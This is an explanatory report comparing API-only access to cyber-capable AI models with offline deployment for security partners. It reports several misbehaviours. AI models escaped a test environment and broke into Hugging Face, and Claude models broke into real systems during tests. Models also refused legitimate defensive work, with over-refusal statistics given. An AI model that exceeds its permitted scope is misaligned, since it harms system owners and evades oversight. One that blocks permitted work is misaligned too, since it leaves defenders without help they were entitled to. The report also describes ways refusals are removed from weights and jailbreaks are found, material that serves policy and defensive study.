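# API-only access to cyber-capable AI models for security partners, and the alternative of offline deployment

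## What API access and offline deployment mean

Several AI developers now sell models that can find flaws in software and use them to break in, and they restrict who may use the strongest ones. A bank, hospital group or security firm that passes a developer's checks may send work to such a model over a network, but the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. This is called API access because the work is sent through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The alternative is offline deployment, in which the model runs on hardware with no connection to its developer. This hardware is often inside an air-gapped network, which has no link to the internet or any other outside network.

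Developers want to see what customers do with these models and be able to stop them. Many defenders (people who use a model to protect systems they own or have permission to test) would rather not send details of their unfixed vulnerabilities to another company. Some work on networks that can't send requests outside.

### Weights and requests

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. Anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model without its developer, copy it, or train it further.

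Developers limit misuse in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights. They also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block prohibited ones, and a copy of the weights does not include these. Classifiers can be the only difference between a public product and a restricted one. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

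With API access, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer exchanges text with the model over a network. Suppose a bank's security team wants to examine its payment software. A program on the bank's side, usually called an agent or harness, sends the server an instruction and some of the source code. The server confirms that the account has permission, runs any safety checks that apply, passes the text through the model and returns an answer. The answer may be a request to open another file or run a test. The agent does that on the bank's machines and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. A large codebase does not fit into one request. *Daybreak Red*, AWS's documentation for one of OpenAI's cyber models, gives a limit of 272,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Over a long job, much of the code and many of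 the findings pass through the provider's servers.

The customer pays by the token. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned, so a job that sends ten million tokens and gets back half a million costs about $100.

A developer that runs the server can also change which model it runs. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes a model name for security customers that sends requests to whichever cyber model the company currently assigns to it. OpenAI will remove an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the API on 1 February 2027 and tells remaining users to switch to another model before then. A copy on a customer's own disk would keep working after that date, but it would remain the old version.

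### Why finding a flaw and attacking through it need the same skill

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that mistake. A researcher looks for a place where the program accepts input it should not, works out what input would reach that place, then builds the exploit and runs it to see whether the flaw is real. Defenders take all these steps because a long list of unproven flaws is of little use to engineers, and because running the exploit again after a repair shows whether the repair works. An attacker follows the same steps but then uses the exploit on someone else's machine without permission. The code does not show whether the person using it has permission.

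Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those vulnerabilities had been unknown. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. Linux's maintainers can use these exploits to see what needs fixing, but a criminal who obtained them before the fixes were released could use them without modification.

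Developers cannot easily leave this skill out. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking ability of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, a model that is very good at programming will also be good at hacking unless its developer suppresses that ability, and suppressing it also hinders legitimate security work.

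Defensive and offensive work overlap only partly, though. Reading logs after a break-in or rewriting a faulty function helps an attacker much less than a finished exploit does. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues that defenders need attacking skill to predict how AI-driven attacks will unfold. To make use of the difference between the two kinds of work, it proposes confining attacking agents to audited practice networks and distilling what they learn into agents that only defend.

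### Four arrangements, from most to least developer control

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer's servers | Approve users, filter and record requests, replace or retire the model, cut a user off |
| The same model through a cloud company | The cloud company's servers | Approve users and set terms; its view of requests depends on its agreement with the cloud company |
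| A developer's model in a customer's isolated network | Hardware at the customer's site | Choose the customer, set contract terms, supply or withhold updates; it cannot watch requests as they happen |
| An open-weight model on the customer's hardware | Wherever anyone has downloaded them | Very little beyond the licence |

The second arrangement leaves security teams dependent on outside companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced in August that security teams could use the company's cyber models inside the Amazon cloud environments where they already keep their software. A bank can therefore avoid a second round of procurement and use access controls it already knows. But it still has to enrol with OpenAI first, and its requests still go to a machine it does not own. Neither this arrangement nor the first works for a team on an air-gapped network.

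Control changes most sharply between the second and third rows. In the first two, the provider can end a customer's use by refusing the next request. Once the weights are at the customer's site, the developer must rely on contracts and any technical locks it built in beforehand. Much of the dispute is about how well those can work.

The fourth arrangement uses an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, so a defender can copy it to a disk and use it in an isolated facility without anyone's approval. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and that the team must build its own tools around them. Flynn is a vice president at Google and was introducing a competing product, but the point about tools is hard to dispute.

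### Defenders and evaluators

Developers give restricted access to two kinds of outside organisation. One is defenders, who want the model's answers. They need it to help with legitimate exploits instead of refusing, to be available during an emergency, and to work without requiring them to move their confidential data.

Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, often with its safeguards reduced because refusals can hide its abilities. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on such a test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Evaluators have less source code of their own to protect than a bank does, and they care more about which version they are testing, how far the developer has lowered the safeguards, and whether they can examine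 the model's workings as well as its answers.

One programme may serve both users and independent evaluators. When OpenAI widened its security access in April 2026, VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* listed major banks and technology companies as users, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, as independent evaluators. The case for handing over weights differs between the two groups, so an argument for one may not apply to the other.

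### The main programmes in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a trusted-access programme that gives vetted users a more capable model or fewer refusals. All the delivery routes they list for these models fall in the first two rows of the table.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry.

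Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, with better representation of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to admit safety testers, among other groups, next. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, which is too many for a partnership of this kind to admit one by one.

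More models followed, though US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5. Security teams now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also unlocks more cyber capabilities on cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The price has fallen by about two thirds since Mythos Preview, which cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default.

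OpenAI started with a broader group. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and by April was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, quoted in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), the company contrasted this with restricting advanced capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners".

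The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches, and individuals may apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack simulation and vulnerability research, and only organisations may apply. Neither tier removes all refusals. An administrator must turn on the reduced safeguards, and customers may use them only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

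The Red and Blue tiers differ widely in how much advanced work they allow. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to requests for such work, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, responded to 95% of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The version that Blue users received responded to 2%, barely more than the 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

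OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes its model as one that finds and confirms exploitable flaws while keeping to the scope researchers set. Red customers need separate approval to use it and must call it from network addresses registered in advance. Although OpenAI had objected to limiting access to very small groups, it released this model, its strongest for cyber work, to a select few Red customers first, with the rest to follow over some weeks. Anthropic was meanwhile opening applications to security teams at large, so the two companies' programmes look more alike than they did in April.

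Approved customers reach GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API or its coding tool, Codex. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) added Amazon Bedrock as a third route. GPT-6.2 Cyber, announced at the same time, is stronger at security tasks, uses fewer tokens and was "coming soon" to Bedrock, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Eligible customers will get it early through the same three routes, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber网络安全模型，联合AWS提供最高2500万美元云服务抵扣* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网); OpenAI had not set a price or a date for general release.

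Organisations outside these tiers can still benefit indirectly, because OpenAI lets approved security firms build its cyber models into the products and services they sell. Access stays with the firms rather than their customers, as UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* explained. A small water company might therefore get a restricted model's findings without querying the model itself, but some of its data would pass through both the security firm and OpenAI.

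Google's Fairwind Program opened on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners, mostly from governments, critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a comparatively cheap model, to use with CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes and tests repairs. Flynn said the work takes place within an organisation's "secure cloud environment". This is not offline deployment, since Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs applicants to their Google Cloud account team. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, limits use to internal security teams, and forbids partners from sharing or reselling access.

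Google has since gone further, offering these vetted defenders its larger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, Shao reported. Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went first to Fairwind partners, Kovacs (2026) reported on 29 October in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. Twelve days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that Google had opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses.

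## The developers' case for keeping models on their own servers

The fullest statement of the case is OpenAI's plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). OpenAI wants many more defenders to use powerful hacking models, but it argues that wider access has to come with "visibility and control". This means the company must know what customers ask a model to do and be able to change or stop the model. The plan does not discuss offline copies, but OpenAI would have neither visibility into nor control over a copy on a disconnected machine.

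### Reasons the developers give and reasons others suspect

A request to build an exploit reads much the same whoever sends it, so a developer has to judge the sender as well as the text. This matters more once the developer has trained a model to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, offered a method, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused, even for a customer with Blue access. A professional tester might have good reason to ask for this program, but a thief could use stolen cookies to get into someone's accounts. Since the Red model would not refuse the thief, OpenAI has to prevent misuse by other means, and it lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and signed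 statements.

People lie on forms, and criminals steal passwords from honest customers. OpenAI therefore wants to keep monitoring customers after approving them, and argues that "static safeguards are not enough in a dynamic threat environment". If it sees a growing risk, OpenAI says, it can block more kinds of request, lower a customer's usage limits, make users prove their identity again, move them to a weaker tier or remove them.

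The company also compares suspected misuse with outside intelligence about hacking groups. It can do this better than a single customer could. If a criminal group stole logins from a bank, a hospital and a software firm, each victim might notice a few odd sessions at most, while the provider could see the same targets in all three accounts. Providers may not spot such patterns reliably, but they can't look for them at all when the model runs on machines that send them no data.

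Since the summer of 2026, developers have also had reason to watch for misbehavior by the model itself, even when the customer is honest. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that customers feared a similar incident when testing their own companies. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the incident so that it would leave alone anything its user had put off limits. OpenAI also added monitoring to detect when the model breaks rules. An offline copy would keep the training but run without OpenAI's monitoring.

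OpenAI expects that cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide and describes the American lead as temporary. The restrictions, also temporary, are meant to give defenders time to fix their software before that happens. On this view, a leaked model does harm even if criminals would have had something as good a year later, because defenders lose that time.

Observers also suspect self-interested motives. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted in April that critics have often treated AI companies' warnings about their own products as marketing. According to Johnson, some of OpenAI's security customers were angry at a notice saying that the company would use data from some Daybreak Blue sessions to improve its models, even if the user had opted out. They feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models to compete with them.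 OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, replied that customers could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

The revenue motive is an inference from how the companies charge. A developer that sells tokens earns money on every request, whereas a customer with its own copy could run it all day without paying per request. The evidence for protecting trade secrets is more direct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists theft of intellectual property among the usual risks the company's security team deals with. Fear of cyberattacks can't be the whole explanation, because the companies also keep most of their ordinary models on servers, including older ones with much less hacking skill.

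Mixed motives do not make the security argument wrong. They are a reason to check what control of the server actually achieves.

### A hospital's request on OpenAI's servers

Suppose a hospital group's security team suspects that a flaw in its patient-records software lets outsiders read the records. The team wants GPT-6 Cyber to build an exploit and run it against a test copy of the software to find out whether the flaw is real. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes what has to happen first.

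The hospital fills in a form about itself and the work it plans. Persona, a company that checks identities, contacts the hospital to verify that it is a real business, and OpenAI then decides whether the hospital is suitable. Approval for Daybreak Blue does not include Red, and approval for Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says that a commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access. The hospital must also make its staff log in through its own central system, known as single sign-on, which lets it remove a departing employee's access by closing one login.

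OpenAI's approval doesn't reduce the safeguards automatically. A customer's account is divided into projects, each with its own keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves. An owner of the whole account has to turn on Red for a particular project. The person who runs that project can't do it, and nobody can turn it on for an account's default project. This keeps the hacking model separate from, for example, a hospital's appointment chatbot, which uses a different project's key. OpenAI also forbids customers from connecting Daybreak to anything the public uses.

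By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, with a limit of 50 addresses or ranges. OpenAI checks the address from which a request reaches its servers, after it has passed through any firewall or VPN. Someone who copied the key and tried it from home would get an error, but an intruder working from inside the hospital's network would get through.

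The request must name GPT-6 Cyber and include a separate setting to request Red's reduced safeguards, because neither choice triggers the other. Anyone with a working key can do both, so this step prevents accidental use but does little to stop deliberate misuse.

OpenAI warns that it may still refuse some higher-risk work after approving a user. Its officials told reporters that it has also added more frequent check-ins from GPT-6 Cyber to OpenAI when a user asks for something high-risk, Johnson reported. If OpenAI blocks the hospital's harmless test by mistake, the team can't switch off the filter, but it can send OpenAI's support staff the error message, the time, the request's ID number and a description that leaves out confidential details. A separate data agreement determines how much of the request OpenAI keeps.

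OpenAI can revoke access without the hospital's cooperation. Every request has to pass the permission check, so once OpenAI changes its own records, the next request fails. An agent halfway through a long job also stops, because it needs a new answer from the server for each step. The hospital can do the same on a smaller scale by turning off the project or cancelling its key. Revocation doesn't affect answers the server has already sent, so a thief who used the hospital's account to build an exploit would still have it after OpenAI closed the account.

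Most of these steps protect an honest hospital from its own mistakes and from outsiders with stolen keys. They protect much less against a dishonest employee who is on the approved list, works from the right building and uses the right project. OpenAI's only defenses against that employee are its filters, its monitoring and the model's remaining refusals.

### The same request on an offline copy

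OpenAI does not list offline delivery as an option for GPT-6 Cyber. If it did, a hospital could receive the weights on a disk and run them on a network with no outside link.

| Check | On OpenAI's servers | On an offline copy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the hospital | OpenAI can reconsider it at any time | OpenAI decides once, before delivery |
| Separate project and key | OpenAI's server enforces them | The hospital can build its own version, which its administrators can also remove |
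| Registered network addresses | The server rejects requests from elsewhere | The air gap keeps outsiders away while the file stays inside |
| Setting on each request | Required for reduced safeguards | The hospital decides |
| Refusals trained into the model | The customer cannot train them away | They last until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Filters around the model | OpenAI runs and updates them | None, unless OpenAI supplies them and the hospital leaves them on |
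| Logs | OpenAI can examine what its data agreement allows | Only the hospital has them |
| Revocation | The next request fails | OpenAI can demand deletion but cannot carry it out |

The offline hospital does better on one row because an air gap is stricter than a list of approved addresses. A criminal on the internet cannot reach the model at all. Losing the other checks may do little harm as long as the hospital is honest and the file stays where it is. The developers' argument is mostly about what happens if the file gets out.

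### Why a developer cannot take weights back

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A developer also cannot confirm that a customer has deleted every copy. Even a customer who signs a statement saying so in good faith may have overlooked an old backup in another building.

Companies have already lost control of model weights they shared with outsiders. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, knew of one leading model whose weights had leaked beyond recovery, and perhaps a second. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had put a hidden mark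 in that copy, which can help trace a leak to its source but can't recover the model.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's refusals, because developers create refusals through training and further training can undo them. OpenAI did this deliberately when it trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answers nearly all the advanced hacking requests that Sol almost always refuses. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered only 57.3% of those requests, according to OpenAI, and security researchers had complained about the refusals.

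Outsiders can weaken a model's safeguards if they can retrain it or edit its weights, sometimes for very little money. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid much of its safety training. The researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping weights on a server is not enough if customers can retrain the model there. OpenAI does not support fine-tuning for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 models whose weights anyone could download, and showed that editing the weights directly could suppress refusals without retraining and with little damage to the models' other abilities.

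Some researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive this treatment. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from their models' training text. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 steps of further training. The method suits specialised knowledge that a model can do without. It would be much harder to apply to hacking if Anthropic is right that hacking ability comes from general skill with software, because the developer would also have to remove much of the training text about programming.

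The removal of refusals is a weaker objection for the models that defenders want most, though, because a Red model has few refusals left to remove. Its theft would matter because the thief could then use it without identity checks, filters or monitoring.

The remaining difficulty with an offline model is updating its safeguards. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. It planned to continue automated attacks throughout the model's release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreak. When OpenAI changes a filter on its server, the change applies to every customer's next request. With an offline model, someone would have to take the same fix to the hospital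 and install it.

An honest hospital would probably install the update, perhaps some weeks late, and that delay is manageable. But a criminal with a stolen copy would never install it, so the developer would permanently lose the ability to update that copy. The case for keeping models on the developer's servers therefore depends heavily on how likely theft is.

### How attackers might steal weights

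RAND based its study on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It identified 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking into the building. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

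The study sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation:

- amateurs;
- professional hackers looking for easy opportunities;
- criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees;
- leading state-level hacking organisations on routine operations;
- the most capable of those organisations on their highest-priority operations.

RAND then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method. They judged eight of the methods infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. They agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but less about states, and nearly all worried about insiders. The scores are for an average technology company with common security measures, so they do not estimate the chance of stealing from OpenAI or a well-guarded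 laboratory. They also date from 2024, before AI models could find hundreds of unknown vulnerabilities in a single operating system, so they probably understate what a small criminal group can do now.

Stolen model weights are worth a lot to a thief compared with what it costs to use them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, a thief would mainly need enough hardware to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, which the weights might reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

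Developers have since made theft harder. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, partly because it judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It gave fewer people and programs standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone had allowed it. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

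OpenAI tightened its protections for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that such a model, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The new measures included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

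A hospital could not redirect 150 engineers to guard one file. This is the strongest practical point in the developers' favour, and it becomes stronger as the number of customers grows. If, for illustration, each site with a copy had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with ten sites (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 87% with 200, roughly the number of organisations in Project Glasswing after its June expansion. After a single theft, the thief could copy the file for anyone else.

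A hospital with a small IT department is an easier target than a military laboratory with armed guards and no outside connection. Such a laboratory might protect weights better than the developer does. RAND pointed out that a commercial model has to stay available online, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. But air-gapped networks can still be breached. RAND included digital access to them among its 38 methods, and Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended organisations that had suffered severe breaches.

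Keeping a model on a server does not prevent every kind of copying either. A rival can send the model many requests and train a new one on the answers, which developers call distillation. OpenAI names it as a risk alongside leaks and theft. Distillation takes a good deal of work and produces only an imitation, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original at once. Most of the experts RAND asked about distillation and other methods specific to AI said they were very unsure how feasible these were.

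Keeping weights in a few places also makes those places more attractive to thieves. Platformer observed that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had significantly increased the incentive to steal the model's weights. It also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Someone who broke into a developer's systems might get both the model and its unpublished findings. Offline copies would not remove that target, though, because the developer would keep its own copy.

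### Structured access and giving defenders a lead

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named the idea behind these programmes in *Structured Access* (2022), before the models existed. AI researchers had mostly argued about whether to publish a system or keep it private. Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a system at arm's length, so that the public could have its safe uses without its dangerous ones. This requires developers to limit what users can do and to stop them from bypassing those limits by modifying the system or working out how to rebuild it. Shevlane thought that cloud services would usually do this better than software on the user's own hardware.

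OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which opened in 2020, was an early example of API-only access. The company could turn down applicants and withdraw access, and users never received the weights. OpenAI's current cyber programme adds many more checks to the same arrangement.

Shevlane's proposal aimed to keep dangerous uses away from everyone, but later writers asked how to favour defenders over attackers. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called this "differential access". They suggested promoting access to low-risk cyber tools, managing access to riskier ones and denying access to the most dangerous by default. They still wanted some defenders to have the most dangerous tools, so that they could prepare for attackers getting similar ones.

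OpenAI describes its policy as "controlled acceleration", which means giving trusted defenders powerful models quickly while keeping the means to intervene. Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to a model that Anthropic was not ready to release. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April that open-weight models would take about six months to match the best models at finding bugs. He told Platformer that ransomware gangs could then find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police. Criminals who run a private copy of a model do not leave the records on a company's server that investigators may otherwise be able to obtain.

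Structured access and differential access both require that defenders can use the model and that attackers can't get it or change it. They don't strictly require the developer to own the server. A sealed machine in a government laboratory could meet these requirements, as long as the seal held. Shevlane preferred the cloud because he judged that its controls work better, but better hardware could change that.

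### Could a contract replace technical control?

Hospitals hold patient records, radioactive materials and dangerous drugs, and society relies mostly on rules, inspections and the threat of punishment to ensure that they handle them responsibly. A defender might reasonably ask why AI weights should be treated differently. The developer knows who the customer is, the customer has a reputation to lose, and a contract could require locked rooms, background checks and regular audits.

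OpenAI's application page for Trusted Access for Cyber already sets strict contract terms. Customers may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and may not share their credentials with outsiders. They must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone else has used those credentials. If a customer's misuse leads a third party to claim damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

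That last term is easy to enforce because the model is on a server OpenAI controls. With an offline copy, the company would have to find out about the breach, write to the customer and perhaps go to court, all while the model kept running. A contract also binds only the people who sign it. If a gang stole the hospital's copy, OpenAI could sue the hospital but could not hold the gang to the contract. Most hospitals could not pay for the damage if the gang used the model against banks or power companies. The Mistral leak came from inside a customer's organisation, and punishing that customer would not have removed the file from the internet.

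Honest, skilled customers also make mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow practices that include checking before each test that the environment is sealed, telling the model exactly what it may access, and running a monitor that can stop the test. Even if a contract requires these practices, the customer still has to carry them out correctly every time.

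The same incidents count against the developers too. Anthropic could in principle have watched these models as they worked. It acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. Owning the server lets a developer step in only if it is watching at the time, so an offline copy run by a vigilant customer could be safer than an API run by a careless developer.

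Developers already depend on customers' honesty for some important facts. OpenAI can't tell from a piece of code whether a hospital owns the system it wants to attack, so it asks the hospital to promise that it has permission. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security firms that use the models for clients agree with them on the limits of each test. On its application page, OpenAI accepts that its checks cannot prevent every misuse, but says they reduce the risk enough to let it offer these capabilities to more defenders.

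A contract might therefore be good enough for a few customers that can guard weights about as well as the developer, especially if they have no other way to use the model. It would work poorly for hundreds of hospitals, water companies and software firms, because the weights would be only as safe as the least secure customer's copy. The developers have a strong case against distributing offline copies widely, but a weaker one against allowing any at all.

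## The defenders' case for running a model on their own machines

Many security specialists who recommend local models, which run on a defender's own hardware, begin their case with what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. The company urgently needed a hosted model for legitimate work, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The security team had to use the log to work out what the models had done, which credentials (passwords and access keys) they had touched and which actions were decoys. That usually takes days. The team set up AI agents to read the whole log, and at first ran them on leading models through commercial APIs.

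According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), using outside providers' models for the analysis did not work. The analysis agents had to send the providers large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, and finished the analysis in hours. None of the intruders' data or the credentials in the log left the company.

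Hugging Face later published a longer technical report. According to a summary of it, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable got in the way, and the team replaced them with a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to take up less memory. The team used GLM-5.2 to restore code that the intruders had cut up, compressed and scrambled, and to build a tool for examining the log.

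Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a local model before they need one, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went further, saying he saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

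Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". In a statement in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Delangue has a commercial reason to say this, because his company distributes open models. Nvidia has one too, because it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and sells the chips on which many defenders would run a local model. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), argued that open models strengthen cybersecurity, though he promised that Hugging Face's users would not need Nvidia hardware.

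The incident is good evidence that ordinary API access can fail a skilled team at a bad moment, but weaker evidence about trusted access. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only afterwards, as the news site The Record reported, and membership would not have changed how Anthropic's safeguards treated the log. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not mention having verified status with any provider or say that the blocked requests had let the intruders do more damage.

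### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden on defenders when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of security work. If a hosted model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, which gives the intruder more time during a live break-in. Criminals can avoid this penalty by choosing an open-weight model that refuses less or by removing the refusals from one. Some attackers now put text into their malware to trigger refusals, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology supplier WWT.

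Talos thinks that, until a few months earlier, hosted models were so much better than open-weight ones at reasoning and writing code that defenders could put up with some refusals. Since then, it argues, the newest hosted models have come with tighter safeguards, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Whether an open-weight model is now the better choice depends on a team's own work, so Talos advises each organisation to start by measuring how often its models refuse.

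Talos sells incident-response services, so it benefits when companies worry about being unprepared. It also describes the Hugging Face incident as somewhat worse than Hugging Face did. Talos says switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face reported no delay and stressed how fast the analysis went.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of measurement Talos recommends. It used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting vague answers as well as outright refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 43.8% for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into) and none for log analysis. This suggests that Hugging Face was stopped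 by the attack code in its log rather than by the task of reading logs.

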